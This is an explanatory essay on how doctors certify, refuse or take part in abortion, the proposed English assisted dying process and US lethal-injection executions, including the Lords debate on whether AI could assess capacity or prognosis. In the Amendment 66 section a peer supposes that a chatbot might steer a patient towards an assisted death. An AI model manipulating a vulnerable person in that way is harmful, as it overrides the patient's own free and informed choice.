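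Prosecutors also declined to charge two doctors whom police had investigated for agreeing to approve abortions because of the fetus's sex, which is not a lawful ground. The police thought there was enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, according to the Christian Medical Fellowship (2013), which opposed the decision. One difficulty for prosecutors was that, in the Act's 46 years, nobody had told doctors how to assess the risk to a woman's health, how great it had to be or how to record the assessment.

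The department responded with guidance in 2014. Each doctor must consider information specific to the woman, and signing on a colleague's word alone treats certification as a "rubber stamp". Each doctor still decides, as a matter of clinical opinion, where the threshold of risk lies. The guidance recommends, but does not require, that at least one of the two has seen the woman. The Christian Institute, which campaigns against abortion, objected in *Biggest abortion liberalisation confirmed in new guidance* that official guidance in 1999 had told doctors to give their opinions after consultation with the woman. The wording of the two documents does differ on this point. The 2014 guidance requires each doctor's own judgement but accepts that both may form it from paperwork.

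The CQC found no evidence that any woman at the 14 sites had received poor care, and all the sites stopped pre-signing. HuffPost UK's *14 NHS Trusts 'Pre-Signed' Abortion Documents, CQC Inspection Finds* reported complaints that the CQC's checks had cost £1 million and displaced 580 other inspections of hospitals and care homes. If nearly every early request meets the legal test, a second doctor who reads the file will almost always agree with the first, and doctors at a busy clinic may stop seeing any point in reading it.

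Pre-signed and photocopied forms carried the required authority even though one of the two doctors had not judged the case. In some places this went on for years without anybody outside noticing. In the mental health case of the same year, by contrast, doctors had exercised judgement but lacked valid authority. The evidence does not support a broader conclusion, because most locations were not pre-signing and, where it did happen, another doctor had usually still dealt with the case.

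### Who may refuse

Under section 4 of the *Abortion Act 1967*, people with a conscientious objection have no duty to "participate" in treatment the Act authorises, unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In legal proceedings, the objector must prove that the objection is genuine. The courts have read "participate" narrowly. In *Janaway v Salford Health Authority*, section 4 did not protect a doctor's secretary who refused to type a referral letter for an abortion, because typing the letter was not taking part in the treatment.

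The Supreme Court defined the right to refuse more exactly in *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014). Mary Doogan and Concepta Wood were Catholic midwives who coordinated a labour ward in Glasgow. Their employer accepted that they would not carry out abortions themselves, but they also refused to delegate abortion work to other midwives or to supervise and support the staff who did it. Scotland's appeal court agreed with them in 2013, reasoning that the right covered the whole process of treatment. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that participating meant taking part in a "hands-on" way, so the clause did not cover managing the ward.

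The midwives had a serious argument that someone who assigns a colleague to a task shares responsibility for it. But if every manager, booking clerk and porter could object, a hospital might be unable to offer abortions at all. The Court based its decision on what Parliament had meant in 1967, and left employers to decide what else they could reasonably accommodate.

One of the judges in *Janaway* remarked that signing the certificate did not seem to be part of the treatment, so the statutory right to refuse may protect only the doctor who performs an abortion, not one who approves it. In practice, nobody can make a doctor hold the opinion the certificate requires, and the BMA urges employers to accommodate objectors wherever possible, including in tasks the statutory right does not cover. Doctors who object must tell the patient that she can see someone else and make sure she knows how.

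Letting doctors object protects individual consciences well and hardly obstructs abortion. An objector's patient goes to another doctor, and NHS trusts may advertise posts devoted entirely to abortion work. Independent clinics now provide 81% of abortions. Most of the people who sign the forms have therefore chosen to work in abortion care, and probably few of them refuse lawful requests on moral grounds.

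### Pills at home and the reform of 2026

When Parliament passed the Act, abortions were surgical. Now 87% use pills, and since March 2020 women in England and Wales have been able to take both drugs at home without first visiting a clinic. Ministers introduced this as a temporary pandemic measure, and Parliament voted in 2022 to make it permanent. The woman must consult a doctor, nurse or midwife, but can do so by telephone or video. The doctor must believe in good faith that the pregnancy will not have passed ten weeks when she takes the first drug. In 2023, 200,745 abortions, or 72%, were done this way.

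A nurse may have the only conversation with the woman, and two doctors then certify from the notes. The 2014 guidance allows doctors to rely on information gathered by colleagues if they review it and reach their own opinions. Without a scan, the pregnancy is dated largely from what the woman says.

In 2023 a court jailed a woman who had obtained abortion pills by saying she was about seven weeks pregnant when she was more than thirty. The Court of Appeal later reduced and suspended her sentence. The case strengthened a campaign to stop prosecuting women for abortions. Tonia Antoniazzi, the Labour MP who proposed the change, said police had investigated more than 100 women in five years, some of them after natural miscarriages or stillbirths (CBS News, *Women in U.K. are getting automatic pardons for past abortion convictions*, 2026).

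The Commons backed her amendment in June 2025 by 379 votes to 137 (Verfassungsblog, 2025). According to *Decriminalisation of abortion* (2026), a briefing by the anti-abortion group SPUC, the Lords voted in March 2026 by 185 to 148 to keep it, and by 191 to 119 against making women attend in person before receiving the pills. The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Under section 241 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a woman in England or Wales commits no abortion offence by anything she does in relation to her own pregnancy, at any stage. Automatic pardons for women with past convictions followed in November.

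The reform kept the requirement for two doctors' signatures. The offences in the 1861 Act still apply to everyone except the pregnant woman, although CBS News described Parliament as repealing part of the Act. A doctor who ends a pregnancy outside the Abortion Act's terms still commits a crime.

Opponents say the law now leaves a gap in doctors' control over abortion. The Catholic Herald's *New abortion law removes criminal liability at any stage of pregnancy* (2026) cites a government assessment accepting that a woman no longer commits an offence if she lies to a doctor about her dates to get pills by post. They have a point, since the ten-week limit depends on those dates. The Act still protects the doctor she deceives, provided the doctor's opinion was honest and careful. Supporters of the reform can answer that late use of the pills is dangerous for the woman, which gives her a reason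 to tell the truth, and that the threat of prison did not stop the woman in the 2023 case. A small number of prosecutions can't show how many women give false dates.

### Whether the second signature is worth keeping

In 2007 the House of Commons *Select Committee on Science and Technology Twelfth Report* examined the reasons people gave for requiring two doctors' signatures. The committee found no good evidence that, at least in the first trimester, the rule meaningfully protected women or doctors, and it worried that the rule delayed abortions that would be safer if done earlier. It thought the requirement should be dropped but did not recommend how MPs should vote. Two of its Conservative members, Nadine Dorries and Bob Spink, wrote a minority report calling for tighter laws, according to Family Law's *MPs recommend abortion laws to be relaxed*.

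The BMA adopted a similar policy the same year. It wants women in the first trimester to be able to have an abortion by giving informed consent, as they would for any other treatment, and it notes that no other medical procedure needs two doctors' agreement.

The Department of Health defends the rule by saying that two certificates ensure that doctors observe the law, which protects both them and the woman. Doctors benefit substantially, because two honest certificates give them a defence to a charge that carries a life sentence. Since the 2026 reform, doctors have needed that defence more than their patients have. Women benefit as well, because fewer doctors would offer abortions without a sure defence. A second doctor who reads the notes might also catch a wrong date, or a sign that someone is pressuring the woman.

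Pre-signing puts that protection at risk. If either certifying doctor had no good-faith opinion, the doctor who performs the abortion loses the Act's defence and may have committed a crime. The argument that the rule protects doctors also depends on abortion remaining an offence, and the BMA has argued since 2017 that it should not be one for professionals acting in the course of their clinical practice.

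Northern Ireland already has a lighter rule, under regulations the UK government made in 2020. Up to twelve weeks, an abortion requires only one doctor, nurse or midwife to believe in good faith that the pregnancy is within that limit. Nobody has to compare risks or give a reason. Most later abortions still require the opinions of two professionals. Professionals who break the rules can be prosecuted only if the Director of Public Prosecutions consents. The government included this requirement because it accepted that fear of the old law had discouraged doctors from providing abortions.

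## Assisted dying: doctors' assessments and the proposal to use AI instead

In 1967 Parliament required two doctors' signatures for most abortions. When MPs considered assisted dying almost sixty years later, they wanted more safeguards. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have let a dying adult in England or Wales get help to end their own life only if two doctors and a panel of three approved and a doctor checked again at the end.

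Two bills to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales have failed. The Commons passed the first on 20 June 2025 by 314 votes to 291, according to Bevan Brittan's *Mental capacity, mental health and assisted dying* (2025). In the Lords it attracted 1,285 amendments, of which peers had agreed three by March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, and it ran out of time that spring. Bone's *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons* (2026) reports that the Labour MP Lauren Edwards introduced a second bill on 17 June. It was almost identical to the first, but MPs rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270, according to Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026). Assisting a suicide therefore remains a crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

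### Four decisions

The UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, in the version the Commons sent to the Lords, required four decisions after a person signed a formal request.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they must be satisfied of | If they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | "Coordinating" doctor | Terminal illness, capacity, a settled and informed wish, no coercion or pressure; also age, residence and GP registration | The request goes no further |
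| Second assessment | "Independent" doctor | Terminal illness, capacity, age, a settled and informed wish, no coercion or pressure | The person may ask for one more opinion |
| Panel | A judge or senior barrister, a psychiatrist and a social worker | The same matters, and that the doctors followed the procedure | A new panel hears the case only if the first made a legal error or acted irrationally or unfairly |
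| Final check | Coordinating doctor | Capacity, a settled and informed wish, no coercion or pressure | The doctor withholds help and reports why |

Under the bill, a person was terminally ill if treatment could not reverse their illness and death could "reasonably be expected within six months". For capacity, the bill relied on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which presumes that adults can make their own decisions. Someone lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice.

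The first two decisions were seven days apart. After the panel's approval, the person had to wait another 14 days, or 48 hours if death was likely within a month, and then sign a second request. The coordinating doctor could witness it only after confirming again that the person was terminally ill and had capacity. The person had to perform the final act themselves.

Unlike the Abortion Act, the bill required both doctors to examine the patient and the relevant records, discuss other treatment and palliative care, and explain in a signed report why they were satisfied. The second doctor had to be someone who had not treated the patient's terminal illness and did not work in the same practice or team as the first. The panel had to refuse if any member voted against or abstained.

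The bill left little formal room to refuse people on moral grounds. Doctors who acted as assessors had to apply the criteria, and a panel that was satisfied on every point had to grant a certificate, whatever its members thought of the person's reasons. Under clause 31, people with moral objections could stay out, because nobody had to take part and no doctor had to act as an assessor. The clause also protected objectors from dismissal or other penalties at work. These protections were much wider than the right to refuse in abortion law, which may not even cover signing the abortion certificate.

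### How reliable the assessments are

Westminster Brief reproduces figures on prognosis that Lord Stevens, a former chief executive of NHS England, gave peers from a study of about 98,000 patients in London. Clinicians were right 74% of the time about whether someone would live for two weeks and 83% of the time about survival beyond a year, but only 32% of the time when predicting survival for weeks or months. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, told the Commons that his own six-month predictions were wrong as often as they were right.

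Doctors are probably better at applying the bill's test than the 32% suggests. A doctor who predicts months for a patient who dies in three weeks is wrong, but the patient was within the six-month limit either way. Doctors also tend to overestimate survival. In a study of 468 hospice patients in Chicago, published in 2000, Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont found that doctors overestimated it in 63% of cases and underestimated it in 17%. Doctors who overestimate survival will turn away some people who qualify. Underestimating it is worse and harder to detect, because a person who has an assisted death can no longer outlive the prognosis.

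Baroness Lawlor's amendment, in UK Parliament's *Eighth Marshalled List of Amendments*, would have set a firmer test by requiring two consultants to find an 80% likelihood of death within six months. Few doctors can tell an 80% likelihood from a 65% one by judgement alone, so a rule like this would have pushed them towards statistical software. But in the last large comparison in British palliative care, reported by Patrick Stone and colleagues in 2021, a scoring tool for patients with advanced cancer was only about as accurate as a doctor and nurse estimating together. That tool was simple, and current AI may well do better.

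Agreement about capacity depends heavily on the patient and the assessment method. In 1997 Daniel Marson and colleagues showed five experienced doctors videotaped interviews and asked which people could consent to treatment. The doctors agreed 98% of the time about healthy older people but only 56% of the time about people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Agreement on such patients rose to 76% after training in specific legal standards. Ruth Cairns and colleagues (2005) found higher agreement using a structured interview. Two interviewers separately assessed 55 psychiatric inpatients, and their agreement scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

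Neither study concerned people asking to die, whose wish may seem considered but come from untreated depression. When Linda Ganzini and colleagues surveyed Oregon's psychiatrists in the 1990s, only 6% were very confident that they could tell in a single meeting whether a mental disorder was impairing such a patient's judgement. Ganzini's team later interviewed 58 Oregonians who had sought help to die. Of the 18 who received a prescription for a lethal drug, three met the criteria for depression, and all three took the drug. Depression does not by itself remove the capacity to decide, so the prescriptions may not have been mistakes, but the doctors may not have known that these patients were depressed.

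Under the bill, an assessing doctor who doubted a patient's capacity had to refer the patient to a psychiatrist or another specialist in capacity. Referral in Oregon also depends on the doctor having doubts, and it is rare. The state's report for 2023 counted 367 deaths under its law, and doctors had referred three of those patients for a psychological or psychiatric evaluation. The English bill's panel would have added a psychiatrist to every case, but the psychiatrist might have seen the patient only by video.

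Pressure from relatives is probably the hardest thing to assess. Baroness O'Loan, an opponent of the bill, told peers that doctors suspect only 5% of elder abuse cases. Peers disagreed about whether a video call makes detection harder. Baroness Gerada, a GP, said she had assessed thousands of patients remotely during the pandemic with no evidence of more coercion or harm. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a doctor who misses coercion usually never learns of it. Martin Vernon of the British Geriatrics Society had told a Lords committee that remote assessment of people with complex needs was "nigh-on impossible".

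Software is therefore likely to help with some of these judgements more than others. Most patients' dates of death go on record, so a developer can check a program's prognoses against what happened. For capacity, a developer can check the program only against other assessors' opinions, and a program trained on those opinions will learn the assessors' thresholds along with their skill. Records of coercion contain mainly the cases somebody noticed, so a program could match doctors perfectly on those records and still miss the cases that doctors miss.

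### Amendment 66

On 30 January 2026, peers debated a proposal that AI "must not be used to carry out any functions" under the Act. Baroness Coffey tabled it as Amendment 66, with the support of O'Loan and two other peers.

In her speech, which Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* gives in full, Coffey admitted that the wording was blunt and said she wanted a debate. She feared that a personal process would become one run by chatbots, and that people would trust what the chatbots told them. ChatGPT had once told her that she was a director of the Financial Conduct Authority, which she had never been. She also pointed out that the benefits system had moved from a six-month prognosis to a twelve-month one because doctors were better at judging the longer period.

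O'Loan said that nothing in the bill prevented AI from verifying a person's capacity at the very last moment. She warned that a chatbot might steer a patient towards an assisted death, citing a finding by the government's AI Security Institute that models become more persuasive as they get larger. She said a prognosis tool trained on biased data might too readily label people in some groups as terminally ill. She also worried that, after the death, the records would be the only account of what happened in the consulting room.

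She also relied on the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which she said maintained meaningful human involvement in significant decisions. This slightly overstated the Act's protection. The Act restricts decisions that software makes alone using health data, but allows them in some circumstances, including with the person's explicit consent, which someone seeking an assisted death might readily give.

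Baroness Merron, the health minister, replied that the amendment could make the bill "unworkable and/or undeliverable". The NHS already used AI in imaging and diagnosis, and as it spread to other systems, staff might find it impossible to separate out those used for assisted dying. Gerada said general practice already used AI in telephone systems, patient records and checks for dangerous drug combinations. Under the amendment, a patient whose cancer had been found on a scan read by AI could hardly have gone through the assisted dying process.

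Most speakers accepted that AI could inform a decision as long as a person made it, but they did not put that distinction into words a court could apply. One asked what would stop a busy doctor from using AI as a shortcut. Coffey withdrew the amendment but kept open the option of a narrower one at a later stage, which the bill never reached.

### Does a machine have to be able to go to prison?

Lord Falconer, who was steering the bill through the Lords, thought it already contained the distinction. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that only human beings should make the decisions assigned to the first doctor, the second doctor, the panel, and the doctor present at the end. His "acid test" was that a doctor or panel member who failed to comply with their obligations could go to prison for up to five years. Since nobody could imprison a machine, humans had to make these decisions.

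He described the offence too broadly. Clause 35 mainly punished people who "knowingly or recklessly" gave a professional opinion that was false or misleading in an important respect. It also covered forged or destroyed documents and some failures to record that a patient had cancelled a request. Clause 36 raised the maximum sentence to 14 years for a false opinion meant to help an assisted death go ahead. A doctor who took care but made an honest mistake committed neither offence. It is unclear whether a panel's ruling counted as a "professional opinion".

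Even if the offence had been as wide as Falconer said, his argument would prove only that a human must sign the report. A doctor could spend ten minutes with a patient, give a recording and the medical notes to a program, and sign the report it writes. This would pass Falconer's test because the state would have someone to imprison, even though the doctor had judged nothing.

Falconer could answer that doctors who might go to prison for a false statement will check it before they sign, so signing will still involve judgment. This is the best argument for his view, and it probably holds for many doctors. But it depends on somebody finding out that a statement was false. The patient has died, the family may have known nothing about the request, and the same program may have written the notes that an investigator would read. Prosecutors took no action even against the doctors who had pre-signed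 abortion forms.

The threat would also weaken as the software improved. Recklessness means knowingly taking a risk without good reason. If a program had a better record than doctors, a defence lawyer would argue that relying on it was the careful thing to do.

A person can be qualified to decide without facing the threat of punishment. English judges rule on whether hospitals may withdraw life support, and nobody can sue or imprison them for an honest error. People accept these rulings partly because the judges have heard the evidence and given reasons that a higher court can examine.

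The bill's other clauses supported Falconer better than his own argument did. As in a detention case, the doctor had to hold an "opinion". The bill also required an examination, a conversation with the patient and a written explanation. But it set no limit on how much of the opinion could come from software. Doctors had to call in a specialist only if they had "doubt" about the illness or the patient's capacity, and automation bias could weaken this safeguard, because a fluent, confidently worded report could remove a doubt that would otherwise have led to a referral. A narrower amendment could have dealt with this by requiring each doctor to record a view before seeing the software's report.

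### How many doctors would take part

In 2020 the BMA asked its members whether they would take part in any way if the law let doctors prescribe drugs for patients to end their own lives. Of the 28,986 who responded, 36% said yes, 45% said no and the rest were undecided. Only 26% said they would take part if doctors administered the drugs themselves, which the English bill did not allow. When the Royal College of Physicians asked its members a similar question in 2019, about 25% of 6,885 respondents said they would participate actively and 55% said they would not.

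These surveys are a rough guide. Only about a fifth of the BMA's members replied, perhaps those with the strongest views, and they answered before any bill had specified what taking part would involve. Even so, the figures do not suggest a national shortage of willing doctors. The government estimated in its impact assessment that there would be between 1,042 and 4,559 assisted deaths in the tenth year, and a quarter of Britain's doctors could handle many more.

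Local shortages are more likely. During the debate on Amendment 66, one peer quoted a letter against the bill from all of Plymouth's senior palliative care doctors, and suggested that there would be a temptation to use more AI in places with few willing doctors. Psychiatrists could have been scarce everywhere, because every panel needed one. The Royal College of Psychiatrists had warned in 2025 that there were too few consultants to do the work. If many doctors refuse to take part, they may slow assisted dying down, or they may give a government a reason to change the process so that it requires fewer doctors.

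### What Dutch law would allow

O'Loan told peers that in the Netherlands AI had "already been proposed for use in killing patients" whose doctors were unwilling to take part. Lord McCrea made the same claim, and Coffey directed peers to the journal *AI and Ethics*.

The article appears to be van Kolfschooten (2024), *The prospects of using AI in euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide*. It does say that AI could make euthanasia more accessible where doctors will not participate. But van Kolfschooten, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, was exploring what the law would permit. Dutch law reserves the act for doctors and requires "due medical care", and she immediately questioned whether giving the task to a machine could meet that requirement. The official bodies that had expressed interest in technology were the regional committees that review cases after a death, and they wanted to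 improve existing procedures. O'Loan presented the use of AI as a proposal, when the article had only raised it as a possibility and its author doubted it was lawful.

The Dutch system relies on doctors more than the English bill did. No panel approves a case in advance. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient's suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. The patient does not have to be expected to die within six months. A second, independent doctor must see the patient and give a written opinion. A committee of legal, medical and ethical experts reviews the case after the death and, if it finds fault, refers the doctor to prosecutors and the health inspectorate.

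Van Kolfschooten concludes that European Union law would not prohibit AI at any of these stages. The EU's AI Act would probably class such systems as "high-risk" and subject them to requirements on data quality, risk management and registration. Dutch law is stricter in places. It allows the first doctor to consult software, but the second opinion must come from a doctor who sees the patient. The first doctor would also generally be liable for harm that the software caused, and van Kolfschooten doubts that many doctors would find this attractive.

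She sees more scope for AI in the reviews. In 2022 the committees received 8,720 reports, and their staff classed 95.9% as straightforward. Software could help with that sorting under existing law, but Parliament would have to change the law before a program could review even the simple cases by itself. The committees found that doctors had broken the rules in only 13 cases that year. A program that approved every case would have agreed with the committees more than 99.8% of the time while missing all 13. To show that a program could detect such cases, a developer would need to test it on many more of them than one year supplies. The one study van Kolfschooten cites used 72 case reports.

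### Nitschke's test for capacity

Philip Nitschke, an Australian former doctor who founded the campaign group Exit International, wants software to replace psychiatrists in assessing people who seek an assisted death. In 1996 and 1997 he helped four patients die under a short-lived law in Australia's Northern Territory, which required a psychiatrist to confirm that the patient did not have a treatable depression. He now argues that any adult of sound mind has a right to a peaceful death, and that doctors should not decide who may have one. Since the law still requires mental capacity, he proposes that an AI system test for it by questioning the person.

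He also argues that psychiatrists are inconsistent, and research partly supports him. In 2000 Ganzini and colleagues published a survey of 290 American forensic psychiatrists, who specialise in legal questions. Those with ethical objections to assisted suicide wanted a higher threshold for competence and more review of the patient's decision. This is unusually direct evidence of moral filtering, because the psychiatrists' values affected how much capacity they would demand, which the law treats as a clinical question.

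The software was still in development when van Kolfschooten described it in 2024. Nitschke intends it for use with a device called Sarco, in which a 64-year-old American woman died in Switzerland that September. Swiss police detained several people, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. The group behind Sarco's use in Switzerland had said that anyone wanting to use the device must first pass an ordinary psychiatric assessment. No published trial appears to have compared the software's assessments with those of psychiatrists.

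Such a trial would not settle whether to use the software, because it would compare the software with psychiatrists, and Nitschke's complaint is that psychiatrists disagree with one another. The software would be consistent, but a campaigner for wider access would set its threshold. A developer who opposed assisted dying could build an equally consistent program that almost nobody passed.

People can also prepare for a fixed set of questions. One peer in the January debate warned that people could learn the right answers from online videos, and a relative applying pressure could coach them. A good psychiatrist can depart from the script, telephone the family doctor or come back the next week to see whether the answer has changed. Developers could build some of this into a program, but each addition would restore part of the process that Nitschke wants to remove.

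Philip Nitschke's own experience gives another reason for caution. In 1998 he co-wrote an article in *The Lancet* with the psychiatrist David Kissane and Annette Street about seven people who had sought to use the Northern Territory law. Four had symptoms of depression. The article described psychiatric assessment as a poor safeguard, partly because patients saw it as a hurdle and had reason to withhold information. They would have the same reason to withhold it from a machine, although some people confide more in a computer than in a doctor.

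### Relief from tragic choices

The philosopher John Danaher has a different reason for giving hard decisions to machines. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an autonomous system causes harm and no person is clearly responsible, and most of them want to close such gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that they are sometimes welcome.

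Danaher starts from choices in which every option sacrifices something morally important, so even the best decision leaves a person with reason for regret. People can pretend there is no conflict, accept responsibility and live with the consequences, or pass the choice to someone else. Accepting responsibility can bring guilt and blame out of proportion to anything the person did wrong. Passing the choice to another human only moves that burden to them. A machine feels no guilt, so delegating to one might spare everyone the burden. Danaher does not claim that this is always right, and he accepts that delegation has drawbacks of its own.

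His argument is general, but doctors' experience of assisted dying shows the kind of burden he has in mind. Van Kolfschooten cites a 2016 survey of 3,000 Dutch doctors, who commonly reported that preparing and performing euthanasia burdened them emotionally. She also cites interviews with 17 Dutch psychiatrists, who were particularly reluctant to perform euthanasia.

One reply is that the gap is smaller than it appears, because people chose the software, set its threshold and decided to act on its output, and a bereaved family can blame them. Danaher can accept this and still say that the burden is lighter when the people who set a policy share it than when one doctor at a bedside carries it alone. Falconer would object to spreading the burden this way, because he wanted an identifiable person whom a court could punish.

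Another reply is that the burden does some good. A doctor who expects to remember a death may ask one more question, or refuse. But when the request is lawful and the patient is suffering, the doctor's reluctance also harms the patient. The evidence doesn't show whether doctors who feel the burden more strongly make better decisions or only fewer of them.

It is also doubtful how far an assessor under the English bill would have faced a tragic choice, because the patient would have decided whether to die, while the doctors and the panel decided whether the patient met the conditions. Doctors who found even that too much could have declined the role under clause 31. Danaher's argument supports only replacing the doctor entirely. If AI makes the assessment and a doctor signs it, the doctor no longer decides the case but can still go to prison over it and may still be troubled by it.

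## Executions: doctors who refuse and states that go on without them

In an execution, unlike in assisted dying, the state asks for the doctor's help, and the person who will die has not agreed. Most American states with a death penalty adopted lethal injection, which imitates a medical procedure and can go wrong in ways that a doctor might prevent. The medical associations forbid their members to take part. Refusals by doctors therefore ought to be more likely to stop executions than abortions, and in California in 2006 they did stop an execution.

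### The night two anesthesiologists withdrew

Michael Morales was due to die at San Quentin prison at 12:01 a.m. on 21 February 2006, for the rape and murder of 17-year-old Terri Winchell. His lawyers objected to the way California carried out lethal injection, but did not claim that the method itself or the death penalty was unconstitutional. Staff injected a sedative, then a drug that paralysed the prisoner, then one that stopped the heart. Both sides accepted that if the sedative failed, the prisoner would feel suffocation and excruciating pain, and the paralysis would hide it. According to the Ninth Circuit appeal court's ruling in his case, *Morales v. Hickman* (2006), prison logs suggested that at least six of 13 prisoners might have kept breathing after the sedative should have stopped them.

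On 14 February Jeremy Fogel, a federal district judge, said California could execute Morales either with sedatives alone or with someone trained in anaesthesia checking that he was unconscious and stayed so. The Los Angeles Times' *Change in Lethal Injections Ordered* reports that officials opposed using sedatives alone because death might take 45 minutes. Fogel had also asked whether a device could monitor the prisoner's consciousness. Officials knew of none that was both effective and easy to obtain, and suggested that the warden could watch him instead.

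The state chose the second option and found two willing anesthesiologists, the doctors who keep patients unconscious during surgery, in only two days. The court let them remain anonymous, according to the surgeon Gawande's *When Law and Ethics Collide* (2006).

Morales appealed, arguing that a doctor who could only watch would be no use to him if he woke up. The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal on 19 February because it read Fogel's order as allowing the doctors to step in and make him unconscious again. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next day. Morales had lost in every court, but the Ninth Circuit's interpretation led the doctors to withdraw. They had been willing to certify that he was unconscious, but not to treat him so that the execution could continue. In a statement read out by a prison spokesman, they called what the courts now asked of them "ethically unacceptable".

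Accounts differ on when the doctors withdrew. The Death Penalty Information Center, a research group critical of capital punishment, says they did so hours before the scheduled execution. In *Death Penalty in Limbo After California Postponement*, Sullivan reported for NPR that the doctors handed the warden a note just after 2 a.m., after the time Morales was scheduled to die.

Later that day Fogel allowed the state to use the sedative alone, but he required licensed medical personnel to administer it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Doctors and executions*. California could not find anyone, and the death warrant expired. In December 2006, after a four-day hearing, Fogel ruled that the state's procedure risked unconstitutional suffering. He told officials to revise it, and California has not executed anyone since. Members of the execution team had admitted that they had not followed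 the manufacturer's simple directions for preparing the sedative, according to Litton's *Physician Participation in Executions, the Morality of Capital Punishment* (2013).

### What the refusal caused

The doctors' refusal almost certainly kept Morales alive that night, since no court would have stopped the execution if they had stayed. But their refusal could stop it only because his lawyers had persuaded a judge to require a trained person at the execution. California had carried out its earlier lethal injections without an anesthesiologist checking for consciousness, so no anesthesiologist could have prevented them by refusing.

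The refusal also led to the hearing, because Fogel's February order provided for one if the state failed to meet his conditions. If Morales had been executed, his claim would have ended, but other condemned prisoners had filed similar suits, and one of them might have obtained the same ruling later.

The two doctors had little to do with the years of delay that followed. According to Prison Legal News' *California's Lethal Injection Protocol Invalidated for Failure to Comply with APA*, a state court blocked the revised procedure because officials had skipped the public rule-making that California law requires. In September 2010 the state set a date to execute another prisoner, Albert Greenwood Brown, but Fogel halted the execution while the litigation continued. Relatives of murder victims, including Winchell's family, sued over the delays and won a promise of a new single-drug procedure.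 The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman*, a history of the case, records that a state agency rejected the resulting proposal in December 2016, partly because it was inconsistent and poorly justified. Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium on executions in March 2019.

Texas and Florida have executed many people since 2006, though their doctors are subject to the same professional ethics as California's. California differs because of its courts, bureaucracy and politics. Opponents of the death penalty there made good use of the time that the doctors' refusal gave them.

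### A strict rule with weak penalties

The American Medical Association (AMA) first condemned doctors' participation in executions in 1980, when a state was planning the first one by lethal injection. Its current rule, reproduced in ProCon's *Is Participation in Executions Ethical for Medical Professionals?*, forbids doctors to cause the prisoner's death, help someone else cause it, or do anything that could automatically cause it. They may not monitor the prisoner's heart, even remotely, give technical advice, or attend as doctors. They may give a prisoner who asks something for anxiety before the execution, and may certify the death once someone else has pronounced it. The AMA lets each member decide whether capital punishment itself is right. Associations of nurses, physician assistants and emergency medical technicians also condemn participation by their members.

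The AMA can do little to a doctor who ignores it. Alper, a law professor who worked at a death penalty clinic, points out in *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions* (2009) that it can only expel a member, and that about 80% of American doctors did not belong to it. State medical boards can take away a licence, but by 2009 no board had disciplined anyone for taking part in a lethal injection. Only seven states with the death penalty referred to the AMA's ethics in their rules for doctors. In a survey that Gawande cites, only 3% of doctors knew of any guidelines on taking part in executions.

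Anesthesiologists have had more reason to worry about taking part in lethal injections since 2010, when the American Board of Anesthesiology announced that it could revoke the certification of members who did. Many hospitals require that certification. The policy doesn't apply to family doctors or emergency physicians, who can do much of the medical work involved in an execution.

In January 2007 North Carolina's medical board, which licenses the state's doctors, warned that it would punish any doctor who did more than observe an execution. A judge had earlier said that a doctor must monitor the prisoner's vital signs. After the board's warning, a judge stayed five executions, according to the Pew Research Center. The corrections department sued, and in 2009 the state's Supreme Court ruled against the board. State law required a doctor to be present, and the court said that punishing doctors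 for this "would elevate the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly". Courts in Georgia and California had already refused to make medical boards act against doctors who took part in executions.

Opponents had also tested the rule's reach by filing a complaint against Kentucky's governor, Ernie Fletcher, a licensed doctor who had signed a death warrant. The state's board unanimously dismissed the complaint because he had acted as governor.

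### Laws that protect and hide the doctor

Besides relying on the courts, some states passed "safe harbor" laws that forbid medical boards to discipline doctors for helping with executions. Illinois passed one after a 1994 complaint about the doctors who would attend the execution of the serial killer John Wayne Gacy. At least eight states declared that lethal injection is not the practice of medicine, which puts it outside a medical board's authority. Many states also keep the names of execution staff secret, and Alper quotes an Illinois law that barred records of their identities as evidence in any court.

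The secrecy is partly a response to harassment. One of the doctors Gawande interviewed had to testify about his work, and a local newspaper reported it. He arrived at his clinic to find a sign on the door calling him "THE KILLER DOCTOR", and someone challenged his licence. The AMA's rule had not stopped him from doing the work, but he gave it up after the publicity, even though the board upheld his licence and, by his account, 90% of his patients supported him.

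For the same reason, secrecy harms the public. A prisoner's lawyers cannot easily check the competence of a doctor they cannot name, and patients cannot choose to avoid that doctor. In *Physician Participation in Executions*, Emanuel and Bienen (2001) argued for abolishing anonymity. Secrecy laws let a state keep a doctor's skill and reassuring presence while removing most of the accountability that a licence normally brings.

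### Doctors who take part

Gawande traced 15 medical professionals who had helped with executions. Four doctors and a nurse agreed to talk, and together they had taken part in at least 45 executions. None was zealous about the death penalty, and most said they had taken on the role gradually, without quite noticing. The doctor with the sign on his door had agreed only to watch a heart monitor, as a favour to a prison warden who was his patient. When technicians could not find a vein at a later execution, everyone looked at him, and he found one himself.

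A second doctor agreed to pronounce death but refused to do more, even when staff asked him for advice. The execution team found other people to help. He kept his own conscience fairly clear but didn't prevent anything, much like a doctor in Britain who won't perform abortions.

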